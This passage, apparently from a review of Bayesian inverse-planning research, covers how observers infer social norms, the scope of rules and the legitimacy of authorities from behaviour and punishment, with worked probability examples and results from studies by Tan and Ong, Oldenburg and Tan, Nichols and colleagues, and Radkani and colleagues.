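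All this assumes that people's tastes vary independently. If everyone in the village had the same taste, the three days of observations would raise the probability of a norm only to 0.38, because a shared dislike of apples would explain them all. The hierarchical model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assumes that members of a group have similar values, so it could easily misclassify a norm as a shared preference. An observer can distinguish the two by watching the same people when the norm does not apply, for instance when the bowl is full.

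### Trays and litter

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether people use Bayesian inference to learn shared norms from others' behavior. Their example is a traveller in a foreign cafeteria who sees a diner carry a tray all the way across the room to a return point. The diner may enjoy returning trays, but more probably the cafeteria has a norm that diners return them.

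Their model has two agents, an actor who can follow or break a possible norm and a judge who can object if the actor breaks it. Each has a desire, D, and takes an action, A. The observer's belief in the norm after seeing the actor is

P(N | A) ∝ P(N) × the sum, over the actor's possible desires, of P(D | N) × P(A | D, N)

and the judge's response adds a second sum of the same kind. Tan and Ong compared three versions of this theory, which differ in how norms affect people:

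- Fully connected: a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly.
- Joint effect: norms and desires both affect actions, but a norm leaves desires as they were. This roughly matches Kant's division between duty and inclination.
- Desire mediation: a norm affects actions only by changing what people want, a view that Tan and Ong associate with Hume.

Two cut-down models left out norms or desires altogether.

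Tan and Ong recruited 200 people in the United States online and gave each of them two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table while Casey looks on. In the other, Avery drops some crumpled paper in the street and Darcy sees it. For each story, each participant answered one of five sets of questions. Four sets asked for the model's inputs, such as how likely Bailey is to return the tray if the norm exists but Bailey doesn't want to. The fifth asked for conclusions, such as how likely the norm is, given that Bailey left the tray. About 50 people per story answered the fifth set. Tan and Ong put the average inputs into Bayes' rule and compared the results with the conclusions people gave in the fifth set.

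| Correlation with people's conclusions | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The program took its likelihoods from people's own estimates rather than computing them by planning. The experiment therefore tests whether people's beliefs about norms are consistent with Bayes' rule, but doesn't test whether people derive those beliefs from a model of rational choice.

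Participants' assumptions favored the fully connected version. They thought that a norm changes what people want, which the joint effect version leaves out, and that it changes what people do even when their desire stays the same, which desire mediation leaves out. In the tray story, however, both of these versions matched people's conclusions better than the fully connected one, and the model without norms matched them equally well. Judging by the list of questions, each correlation is based on only about eight average judgments, so the difference between 0.944 and 0.981 means little.

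The litter story distinguishes the versions better. When Avery drops the paper, the desire mediation version explains the act mainly by Avery's wish to drop it, so its predicted belief in the norm falls less than people's did. The fully connected version predicts the larger fall. Tan and Ong suggest that a prohibition reveals the difference because it usually conflicts with what people want. In both stories, people's belief in the norm fell after the violation and rose again if the onlooker objected.

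Many participants were already nearly certain of the norms before anyone acted, so their belief could not rise much. Tan and Ong recommend testing people in a less familiar setting. Their stories also had only one actor, so the study could not show how evidence builds up over many people.

### Unfamiliar groups and close friends

In *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people how probable it was that a group of five cartoon characters had a norm of moving in straight lines. Before participants saw any movement, their estimates were close to 0.50. The estimates then rose with the number of characters that moved in a straight line. In a second experiment, some characters moved in other ways. Estimates fell below 0.50 when only a quarter of the characters shown moved straight, stayed near 0.50 when half did, and rose well above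 0.50 when three quarters did.

People who only counted conforming characters would show the same pattern, so Duan and colleagues compared their Bayesian model with one that tracks frequency. Both predicted people's judgments. In a stricter analysis that allowed for differences between conditions, the effect of the Bayesian predictions was 0.49 (95 per cent interval −0.04 to 0.99), while the interval for frequency tracking ran from −3.31 to 4.80. The Bayesian model did better, but its interval just includes zero, so the evidence that people do more than count is weak.

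Duan and colleagues conclude from a third experiment that people can infer a norm without inferring desires. In the apple example, by contrast, knowing Dina's tastes made a large difference. The two results may be compatible, because a cartoon character has no obvious reason to want a straight path, so desires explain little of its behavior. But when a path requires no sacrifice, it is also hard to tell a norm from a habit, and some participants may have been reporting what the group usually does.

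Some constraints bind only two people. In Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, the main example is two people, Alice and Bob, who share food by taking bites from the same dish. Anybody watching would guess that they are a couple or close friends. Chen and colleagues explain this by giving a joint action two kinds of cost, physical effort and social discomfort:

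discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk is how much the action exposes the two people to each other, intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. The model assumes everyone knows that closeness makes sharing food easier, so an observer who sees two people share food can infer how close they are.

Suppose sharing a burrito has a risk of 4, γ is 1, and fetching a knife instead takes an effort of 2. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, two people with an intimacy of 0.9 share with a probability of 0.83, and two with an intimacy of 0.1 do so with a probability of 0.17. If an observer initially considers the two levels equally likely, seeing the pair share raises the probability that they are close from 0.5 to 0.83. If fetching a knife took an effort of 5, that probability would rise only to 0.55, because even near strangers would probably share.

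Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments in which 1,554 participants read everyday stories and judged the pair's desires, surroundings or relationship. They report that the model captured all three kinds of inference. The rival models left out either discomfort, as earlier inverse planning models do, or effort and desire, treating shared food as a direct sign of intimacy.

### Learning many norms at once

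In these experiments the observer considered a single norm or relationship. A newcomer to a real community doesn't know which of many possible norms apply, and several may apply at once. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a program to address this problem. The study is a simulation without human participants, so it shows what such a learner could do rather than what people do.

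Agents move around a grid, where they gain 1 for every apple they eat and pay 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster where other apples surround them, and more slowly as a nearby river fills with dirt. Colors mark each agent's territory and role: cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian". The norms take two forms:

- A prohibition names a kind of action and a result that the action must not have. For example, an agent must not move onto a square that holds an apple and lies in somebody else's territory.
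- An obligation names a triggering condition, a goal and a deadline. For example, when dirt covers more than 30 per cent of the river, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

An agent normally plans how to collect the most apples, subtracting 1 from its reward for each breach of a prohibition. When something triggers an obligation, the agent stops collecting and plans how to reach the required goal, still avoiding breaches. Obligations that arise together wait in a queue. As in the maze with Small and Large, the planner gives each action a long-run value, but here the agent takes the action with the highest value.

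The learner uses this planner to interpret what the others do, but assumes that they choose by the softmax rule:

P(norm | actions) ∝ P(actions | norm) × P(norm)

The program has 68 candidate norms (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations). These could combine into about 3 × 10²⁰ sets, too many to check, so the program updates the probability of each norm separately, calculating the likelihood as if that norm were the only one. It also assumes that the other agents know the norms for certain, so it does not have to model their beliefs.

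Every candidate norm starts with a probability of 0.05, and the learner obeys it once the probability reaches 0.95. The evidence must therefore multiply the norm's odds by 361. This takes nine observations if each is twice as probable with the norm as without it, or 62 if each is only 10% more probable.

In Oldenburg and Tan's main experiment, which they ran 13 times, three experienced agents followed two prohibitions and three obligations, and a fourth agent had 300 steps to infer them. This learner acquired most of the five norms in that time, whereas methods that learn habits from reward, without a model of norms, need millions of steps. Recall is the share of the real norms that the learner accepted, and precision is the share of the accepted norms that were real. The two right-hand columns are rough calculations from these averages.

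| Steps | Recall | Precision | Real norms accepted | False norms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 3 | 4 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4 | 8 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4 | 9 |

As the learner observed more, it inferred more of the real norms but also more false ones. The number of false norms depended little on the number of real ones. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, the final precision was 0.06 and the recall 0.57, which again implies about nine false norms.

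### False norms and a missed one

The learner inferred some false norms about situations that never arose. For example, it often concluded that nobody may move when dirt covers more than 55 per cent of the river. The river never got that dirty, because agents kept cleaning it for other reasons. Oldenburg and Tan describe such cases as prohibitions that agents fulfil by accident.

Others came from overlap between the candidate norms. The list contains seven versions of the cleaner's duty, with thresholds from 30 to 60 per cent dirt, and an agent who follows the first also satisfies the rest. A careful observer would notice that one norm is enough to explain the cleaning, but the program cannot account for this because it evaluates each norm separately.

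For example, suppose two candidate norms each have a prior probability of 0.05, and the observed cleaning is 400 times as probable if at least one is in force as if neither is. If the learner evaluates each norm separately, the probability of each rises to 0.955, and the learner accepts both. If the learner evaluates them together, the probability that at least one is in force is 0.98, but the probability of each is only 0.50, and the probability that both are in force is 0.03.

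Some of these mistakes don't matter. If cleaners must act at 30 per cent dirt, they must also act at 40, so a learner who believes in both duties will behave correctly. The precision of 0.32 therefore makes the learner look worse than it is. Wrongly inferring a ban on moving when the river is dirty is more serious, because it would stop the agent from doing things that the others allow.

The learner tended to miss the norm that required the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples. After 300 steps, its average belief in this norm was 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the grid to pay, and often failed to do so in time. The learner counted these failures as evidence that no such norm existed. People easily distinguish trying and failing to comply from not trying. They can see, for example, that a man who runs to the post office and finds it shut was trying to send his payment. To make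 the same distinction, the learner would need a forward model of how often agents who are trying to comply will fail.

This weakness affected whether norms survived. Oldenburg and Tan also simulated communities in which old agents died and newcomers with weak beliefs replaced them. A prohibition on eating too many apples lasted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because every agent's behavior was evidence for it. The obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each applied to a single role, so a newcomer had only one or two agents to learn it from. The agents also reconsidered every ten steps which norms to obey, and sometimes abandoned an obligation halfway through fulfilling it. When a group started with no norms, its members came to agree on some, but many of these served no purpose, such as a rule against moving while facing east.

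Language models also confuse norms with other regularities. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a model joined a community whose members had to use a smiley face. Some members also happened to write in lowercase or add exclamation marks, and the model copied these habits along with the norm. The paper compares this with over-imitation in children, who copy an adult's pointless actions, perhaps because they think the actions are socially important.

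*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed language models in simulated cafés and shops, each with one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as a rule that the queue must form a zigzag. After 200 steps of interaction, the best model completed its tasks without a violation in 55.3 per cent of tests. The models learned something when others penalized them for violations, but hardly anything from watching other agents comply. Oldenburg and Tan's program learns from compliance, which suggests that a model of how agents plan under norms gives a learner something these language models lack.

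### How far a rule reaches

A child who knows that a rule exists still has to work out whom and what it covers. A rule against breaking toys may or may not forbid letting somebody else break one. In 2016, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, proposed that people settle such questions with the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words:

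P(examples | rule) = (1 ÷ size of the rule)^n

The size of a rule is the number of cases it covers, and n is the number of examples. When several rules fit all the examples, the one that covers the fewest cases gives each example the highest probability.

The philosopher Joshua May explains the principle with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023). A friend picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it 12 times out of sight, always getting a number below 6. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but a six-sided die is 459 times as likely to produce them as a ten-sided one.

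Adults usually correct children for what they do rather than for what they let happen. By the size principle, a child who hears only such corrections should conclude that the rule covers only actions. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes what happened when Nichols and colleagues taught adults new rules from sample violations. When the examples showed somebody causing a result, participants applied the rule to other ways of causing it, but not to failures to prevent it. They extended it to failures only if the training included an example of one.

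*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single example was enough for this narrow reading. The size principle cannot explain that by itself. If the wide rule covers twice as many cases as the narrow one, one example raises the probability of the narrow rule only from 0.50 to 0.67. Ayars and Nichols propose that people also expect rules in general to concern actions, because most of the rules they know do. Their evidence is that participants who had just learned three rules against allowing a result were more likely to think the next rule also forbade allowing a result.

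The best numerical test concerns which people a rule covers. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon wearers, all from one group, and labelled each as breaking a rule. Participants judged whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

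If the group in the video makes up 20 per cent of the island's population, four examples from it are (1 ÷ 0.20)⁴, or 625, times as probable under a rule for that group as under a rule for everyone. If the group makes up 80 per cent, the ratio is only 2.4. An observer with no initial preference between the two rules should therefore apply the rule to the other group much less often when the examples come from a small minority.

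| Share of the island in the group from the video | Predicted rate of applying the rule to the other group | Adults' rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.002 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0.48 |

Adults' responses shifted in the predicted direction, and a simple tendency to think in groups cannot explain this, because both groups behaved alike on every island. But the adults applied the rule to outsiders far more often than predicted. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior in favor of rules that include everyone, but no single prior fits the figures. A posterior of 0.28 on the first island requires a prior of 0.996 on an inclusive rule, while 0.48 on the third requires only 0.69. Either people's priors differ widely, or people give a sample less weight than the formula does. The second explanation would make sense because the formula assumes that the examples in the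 video were chosen at random from everybody who was breaking the rule, and participants had no reason to be sure of that.

Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children over video calls. Seven- and eight-year-olds responded to the size of the group much as adults did. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, although the rules they stated varied with the size of the group.

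The size principle uses Bayes' rule, but it is not inverse planning, because the learner has no model of what the people on the island want or how they choose. The learner sees examples that somebody has already labelled as violations, and the likelihood depends on how those examples were picked. In inverse planning, the learner sees unlabelled actions, and the likelihood comes from the agents' reasons for acting.

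Evidence of compliance and evidence of violations also bias the learner in opposite directions. In a park with ten paths, an observer sees four people walk, all on paths 1 to 5. If walkers choose at random among the permitted paths, these walks are ten times as probable under a rule that closes paths 6 to 10 as under a rule that closes only path 10. Compliance therefore favors the broadest prohibition that fits the observed walks. If a warden instead turns back four walkers, all on paths 9 and 10, the size principle favors a rule that closes only those two paths by a factor of 39 over one that closes paths 6 to 10. A learner who sees only compliance is likely to infer too many restrictions, as Oldenburg and Tan's program did, while one who hears only about violations is likely to infer too few.

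Critics of the size principle accept that it is a sensible way to learn a rule but doubt that it explains enough of morality. *Learning social rules* objects that people can also ask what a rule is for. Someone might correctly infer from examples that the law lets men vote but not women, yet struggle to find a purpose for the law that applies only to men. May points out that the evidence in Nichols's account consists mostly of what parents and society call a violation, which is not always a good guide to ethics. Many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so a theory of moral learning has to explain wide rules as well as narrow ones.

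May's main counterexample is the rapid change in American attitudes toward gay people, which occurred across age groups and religious denominations without any authority supplying new examples of violations. May thinks many people came to accept gay people generally because they already loved a child or friend who came out, and could not reconcile that love with their principles. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this process internal alignment. It begins with a conflict between a person's own attitudes rather than with a sample of other people's behavior.

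## Inferring what is wrong, and who is fair, from punishment

The adults who watched the Hibbles and the Glerks had little reason to doubt the labels on the rule breakers. In ordinary life, people often learn that an act breaks a rule by seeing someone punish it, but the punisher may have other motives. A teacher may give a pupil detention for doing something wrong, or out of dislike for the pupil. An observer who doesn't know the rule has to infer from the detention both whether the act was wrong and whether the teacher is fair.

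People treat punishment as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something. But observers don't always accept the message. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, describe a study in which severe penalties for academic cheating did not increase disapproval of cheating among students who distrusted their institution. In another, young adults who had shared music files thought file sharing less unethical when the proposed sanctions were more severe. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in a longer study with the same title, explain both kinds of result with one inverse planning model.

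### What the punisher weighs

In the forward model, an authority sees somebody (the target) do something and chooses a response p: do nothing, punish mildly or punish harshly. Each response has a utility:

U(p) = α_target × U_target(p) + α₀ × α_justice × U_justice(p) + α₁ × α_self × U_self(p)

- U_target is the harm to the target. It is zero if the authority does nothing, and more negative for harsher penalties. The weight α_target is the authority's bias. It runs from −0.5, for an authority that wants to hurt the target, to 0.5, for one that wants to protect the target.
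- U_justice measures how well the penalty fits the act, and α_justice, from 0 to 1, is how much the authority cares about this.
- U_self is the authority's own cost or benefit, such as a fine it gets to keep, and α_self, also from 0 to 1, is its selfishness.

The constants α₀ and α₁ set how much the second and third terms count relative to the first. The fit between penalty and act depends on how harsh the penalty is for that act:

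harshness(p) = η_w × wrongness − η_t × U_target(p) + h₀

U_justice(p) = harshness(p) if harshness(p) ≤ 0, and −γ × harshness(p) if harshness(p) ≥ 0

The constant η_w must be negative so that the same penalty seems less harsh when the act is more wrong. U_justice reaches its maximum of zero when the penalty is neither too lenient nor too harsh, and γ sets how much worse it is to punish too harshly than too leniently.

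The authority chooses by the softmax rule, and the observer inverts that choice:

P(wrongness, α_target, α_justice, α_self | p) ∝ P(p | wrongness, α_target, α_justice, α_self) × P(wrongness, α_target, α_justice, α_self)

The observer knows how much each response hurts the target and benefits the authority, and infers the four unknowns together. Three of them describe the authority's legitimacy, since people regard an authority as legitimate if it seems unselfish, impartial and benevolent. The fourth, wrongness, affects the authority's utility only through U_justice. An authority that does not care about justice therefore punishes an act the same way whether or not it was wrong, so an observer who is sure of this learns nothing about the act's wrongness from the punishment.

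### One penalty, two observers

A simplified example shows how the four beliefs change together. Suppose an act is either harmless (wrongness 0) or seriously wrong (wrongness 1). A mild penalty has a U_target of −0.5 and a harsh one −1, and the authority keeps whatever it takes from the target, so U_self is 0.5 or 1. The authority either cares about justice or doesn't (α_justice = 1 or 0), is hostile to the target or impartial (α_target = −0.5 or 0), and is selfish or not (α_self = 1 or 0). With η_w = −1, η_t = 1, h₀ = 0 and γ = 1, harshness is the size of the penalty minus the wrongness of the act. The remaining constants are α₀ = 2, α₁ = 1 and β = 2.

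The authority punishes harshly. Two observers each start with a probability of 0.20 that it is hostile and 0.20 that it is selfish. Averaged over those possibilities, the probability of a harsh penalty is

- 0.893 if the authority cares about justice and the act is wrong,
- 0.038 if the authority cares about justice and the act is harmless,
- 0.432 if the authority doesn't care about justice, whatever the act.

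The first observer starts with a probability of 0.90 that the authority cares about justice and 0.50 that the act is wrong. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.45 × 0.893 = 0.402 for a just authority and a wrong act, 0.45 × 0.038 = 0.017 for a just authority and a harmless act, and 0.10 × 0.432 = 0.043 for an authority indifferent to justice. These products sum to 0.462. The first product and half of the third cover the cases where the act is wrong, so the observer's belief that it is wrong rises from 0.50 to (0.402 + 0.043/2) / 0.462 = 0.92.

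The second observer is almost sure that the act is harmless, giving it a 0.05 probability of being wrong, but knows nothing about whether the authority cares about justice. The three products are now 0.022, 0.018 and 0.216. The third, which is for an authority indifferent to justice, makes up most of the total, so the observer's probability that this authority cares about justice falls from 0.50 to 0.16.

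| Belief | Trusts the authority: before | After | Thinks the act harmless: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act is seriously wrong | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| The authority cares about justice | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| The authority is hostile to the target | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| The authority is selfish | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The first observer learns about the act from the penalty, while the second learns about the authority. The second also becomes more suspicious that the authority acted out of greed or hostility, because either would explain a penalty that justice does not.

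### Invented societies and unfamiliar acts

Radkani and colleagues wrote six stories about imaginary societies to control participants' initial beliefs. In one, an authority named Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's jats. Participants, all adults in the United States, rated the wrongness of the act and the authority's bias, selfishness and concern for justice on seven-point scales. They did this once before the authority responded and again for each of the three possible responses.

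In the first study, 358 people each read all six stories. One story described the authority as just and another as unjust. Three others described the act as wrong, somewhat wrong and not wrong, respectively. The sixth gave neither kind of information. In every story, the authority neither gained nor lost anything directly by punishing.

When participants believed the authority was just, their ratings of an act's wrongness rose 1.28 points more if the act was punished than if it was not, and 0.61 points more if the penalty was harsh than if it was mild. When they believed the authority was unjust, the difference between punished and unpunished acts shrank by 0.59 points. Penalties also affected judgments of wrongness much less when the story had already described the act.

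In those cases participants learned about the authority instead. If the act was wrong, they ended up rating an authority that punished it 2.22 points higher on concern for justice than one that did nothing. If the act was not wrong, they rated the authority that punished about 1.5 points lower than the one that did nothing. Doing nothing could also damage an authority's reputation, since participants thought an authority that ignored a wrong act was biased in the target's favor.

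Radkani and colleagues tested the model by fitting its constants to five stories and predicting beliefs in the sixth, repeating this for each story. The predicted final beliefs correlated with people's at 0.99 for wrongness, 0.90 for justice, 0.96 for bias and 0.63 for selfishness. But final beliefs are easy to predict, because someone who starts out sure that an act is wrong will usually still think so afterwards, so the first column of the table below gives the correlations for the change in belief.

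The value for selfishness, 0.32, is the lowest of these because the observer can't infer selfishness from a choice in which no response leaves the authority better or worse off. In that case, U_self is the same for every response, so α_self has no effect on the choice.

### Allies, competitors and profits

The second and third studies tested whether the constants from the first would work in new situations. In the second, with 535 participants, the authority was the target's ally, a competitor or neither. In the third, with 361, punishing left the authority worse off, better off or unaffected. Radkani and colleagues did not refit the model to either study.

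For comparison, they fitted four linear regressions to the first study, one for each belief. One set of regressions used only the harm to the target, and another also used the authority's costs and benefits.

| Change in belief about | Study 1, held-out stories | Studies 2 and 3, inverse planning | Studies 2 and 3, harm only | Studies 2 and 3, harm and self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
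| Justice | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bias | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Selfishness | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The inverse planning model's correlations barely fell in the new situations, and its correlation for selfishness doubled once the authority had something to gain or lose. This is good evidence that the model captures more than the quirks of the first study.

The comparison with the regressions is less impressive. The set with self-interest was fitted to a study in which punishing had no stated consequences for the authority, which probably explains the 0.05. The regressions also had no term that let the effect of a penalty depend on how wrong the act seemed. An observer could follow a much simpler rule, that a fair authority gives penalties that match the offense, without imagining how the authority chooses. A regression with that interaction would be a stronger test.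 Radkani and colleagues did add people's starting beliefs to the regressions, but each regression included only the starting value of the belief it predicted, and inverse planning still did better in the first study.

The model depends heavily on how certain people were at the start. The researchers took the average starting belief directly from participants' answers but adjusted the spread around it to improve the fit. An earlier check by Radkani and Saxe makes this adjustment less worrying. They asked 30 people to distribute 100 votes over each scale, a direct measure of each person's uncertainty, and the averaged votes resembled the spread of answers across participants in their main experiment. In the later work, the researchers also kept the same adjustment for the second and third studies.

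As predicted, participants in the second study learned more about how wrong an act was when an authority punished an ally or let a competitor off than when it punished a competitor or let an ally off. A friend has a reason to be lenient, so if a friend punishes anyway, the act was probably bad. The effect was clear when participants knew nothing about the authority's concern for justice, but only marginal when they already thought the authority was just.

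### Selfishness and justice as one trait

The model did not predict two patterns in the third study. Participants thought an authority was more selfish if its response was unjust, whether or not the authority gained anything. They also thought an authority cared more about justice if it acted against its own interest. The model predicted only that self-interest would change the strength of such inferences. For example, an authority that goes against its own interest to punish a harmless act should seem especially unconcerned with justice, and one that does so to punish a serious offense should seem especially concerned with it.

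Radkani and colleagues suggest that people's concepts of selfishness and justice may be more directly connected than they are in the model. The model gives each motive a separate prior, so learning that an authority is unjust is not by itself evidence about whether it is selfish. A prior in which selfish people tend to care less about justice could produce both missing effects without changing the utility function. Such a prior might also be reasonable if the two traits are in fact correlated.

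The observer in the model also takes punishment at face value, whereas authorities sometimes punish to impress an audience. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, had already modelled this from the punisher's side by adding a term for reputation:

U = utility without an audience + α_reputation × P(observers form the desired impression | action)

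A punisher who wants to look unselfish becomes more willing to punish when it is costly and less willing when it is profitable. The researchers used this model to simulate several published experiments. In one, people were less likely to punish an unfair stranger if they received a small payment for it. In another, people punished more when a future partner was watching, but the increase was smaller if they had first had a chance to show generosity by helping someone. The simulations reproduced these patterns, but the researchers chose the model's constants by hand, so the results show that the explanation can work, not how well it fits the data. An observer who suspected that a punisher wanted to look unselfish would treat a costly public punishment as weaker evidence of fairness, much as viewers of *Golden Balls* should discount a public decision to split.

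### The same four punishments in two societies

Authorities often hope that repeated punishment will bring everyone to the same view of an act. In a fourth study, Radkani and colleagues told 57 people that daxing was harmful and wrong, and 56 others that it was harmless. They told another 52 nothing about daxing but said that the authority was just. All three groups then read that on four consecutive days the authority harshly punished somebody for daxing.

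After four punishments, the first two groups ended up close together, with average ratings that differed by 0.05 points for wrongness and 0.31 for the authority's concern for justice. With about 50 people in each group, a real gap of more than half a point could still have gone undetected. The group that thought daxing was harmless and the group that thought it was wrong still differed by 2.00 points on wrongness. These two groups had started out equally uncertain about the authority's motives, but now also differed by 1.66 points on its concern for justice.

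The earlier example gives the same pattern. Here the third observer starts out believing the act is wrong but knows as little about the authority as the second observer does.

| Observer | Act is wrong: before | After four harsh penalties | Authority is just: before | After four harsh penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the authority | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Thinks the act harmless | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
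| Thinks the act wrong | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

However, the disagreement in this example would not last. After ten harsh penalties, the observer who began by thinking the act harmless would assign a probability of 0.74 to the act being wrong and 0.73 to the authority being just. Even a hostile and selfish authority would sometimes have been lenient, so a long run of harsh penalties favors the explanation that the act is wrong and the authority is just. If the observer could also suspect an authority so hostile that it would punish harshly every time, both explanations would fit the record equally well and the disagreement could be permanent. Four punishments are too few to tell whether real observers would keep disagreeing.

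Punishing the same act repeatedly is also an inefficient way to persuade doubters. Suppose the second observer first sees the authority decline to punish the target for another act that everybody agrees is harmless. The observer then trusts the authority more, and one harsh penalty for daxing raises their belief that daxing is wrong to 0.26, compared with 0.13 without the earlier leniency. An authority could therefore persuade more people by not punishing acts they consider harmless.

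People bring different expectations even to invented societies. In the first study, those who scored higher on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which includes deference to authority, initially judged the authorities more just and the acts more wrong. Radkani and colleagues simulated further punishments of a somewhat wrong act from these starting points, and the differences persisted or grew. Outside imaginary societies, *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025) reports from five experiments that people who morally agree with a punished act see the punisher as less legitimate and are less willing to obey the law.

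Distrust that begins with one dispute can also affect the next. Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe (2024), in *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief polarization*, adapted the model to authorities that debunk claims, for example about election fraud. They simulated 243 pairs of groups. The two groups in each pair held the same beliefs about the authority, but one thought the claims 80 per cent likely to be true and the other 20 per cent. After the authority debunked five claims, most pairs were still divided. The authority then debunked claims on a related topic about which both groups had been equally unsure. In some pairs, the groups now disagreed about this topic by up to 30 percentage points, although the median was about 8. Debunking worked best when the groups were unsure of their original views, thought the authority cared strongly about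 accuracy, or thought it was biased in favor of the claims it debunked.

### Whether the disagreement is rational

Radkani and colleagues call these disagreements rational in the sense that observers update correctly from their starting beliefs, even if those beliefs are unreasonable or the conclusions are false.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) analyzes two people who agree on how likely the evidence is under every combination of circumstances and differ only in their priors. Their beliefs must move in the same direction if the evidence depends on a single hypothesis, but can move in opposite directions if it also depends on something else they disagree about. Punishment has this structure, because a penalty depends on both the act and the authority. In the example, one harsh penalty raises the belief that the authority is just from 0.50 to 0.66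 for the observer who thinks the act is wrong, and lowers it to 0.16 for the one who thinks it is harmless.

Beliefs about whether the act was wrong never moved in opposite directions in this way. In the experiments, punishment sometimes failed to persuade people that an act was wrong, but it did not convince them that the act was right. An observer would conclude that only if they thought the authority might want to suppress good behavior, and the model does not include that motive.

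The philosopher Kevin Dorst raises a different problem. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, points out that standard Bayesians cannot expect their own beliefs to move in a particular direction. Today's belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. The observer who thinks the act harmless obeys this rule. Before the authority responds, that observer's possible beliefs in its concern for justice are:

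| Response | Probability that the observer gives it | Belief afterwards that the authority is just |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Mild penalty | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Harsh penalty | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The average is 0.50, which is where the observer started. The experimenters could predict that this observer would lose trust because they had decided that every penalty would be harsh, but the observer did not know this in advance.

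In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that real people can often foresee how their views will change. His example is Nathan, who has no opinion on abortion or gun rights and sees no connection between them. Nathan is about to become politically active and knows that almost everyone who does so adopts either the conservative position on both issues or the liberal position on both. He can therefore expect to become more confident that the two conservative positions are either both right or both wrong, which the rule forbids. Somebody who moves to a neighborhood where most people distrust the police might similarly expect to start seeing arrests as unjust. The punishment model can explain why that person and a former neighbor interpret a given arrest differently, but under that model it would be irrational to foresee the change and not adjust one's beliefs at once. Dorst's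 solution drops the standard assumption that rational people always know what their evidence supports.

It is also uncertain how closely people follow Bayes' rule when it implies more extreme beliefs. Jern and colleagues gave 417 people two conflicting test results about a patient, in some cases chosen so that a Bayesian would become more certain of the initial diagnosis. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent of participants in these cases became more certain, compared with 22 per cent in a control group. Without that question, participants most often became less certain.

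*Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues) repeated the experiment with 314 people and found the same tendency, but average certainty did not rise significantly above the control group's. A model that considered only two hypotheses at a time fitted people better than the ideal Bayesian model did. If observers of punishment have the same limits, they may polarize less than a full Bayesian calculation predicts. In the punishment studies, the close fit to group averages could hide many individuals who reason more simply.

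Gelpí and colleagues then gave 1,206 people similar problems, and for half of them one of the answers would mean higher taxes. That prospect did not measurably change how they responded to the test results. But political views were associated with what people believed before they saw any results. Liberals and moderates, unlike conservatives, already thought human activity was the more likely cause of acid lakes and soil. Motives may therefore affect the priors more than the updating. If so, two people could reason correctly from the same arrest and still disagree mainly because of their political loyalties.

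## Applying the models to large sets of dilemmas and to everyday stories

Someone who judges an arrest has to consider what else the officer could have done, such as giving a warning, and how much each response would have hurt the suspect. In the punishment experiments, the researchers supplied this information. Most models so far also need a researcher to list the options and set their benefits and drawbacks by hand, or to build a grid whose layout determines them. The choice of options matters because an action is evidence of someone's principles only in comparison with the alternatives, such as fetching a knife for the shared burrito.

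### Moral weights from the Moral Machine

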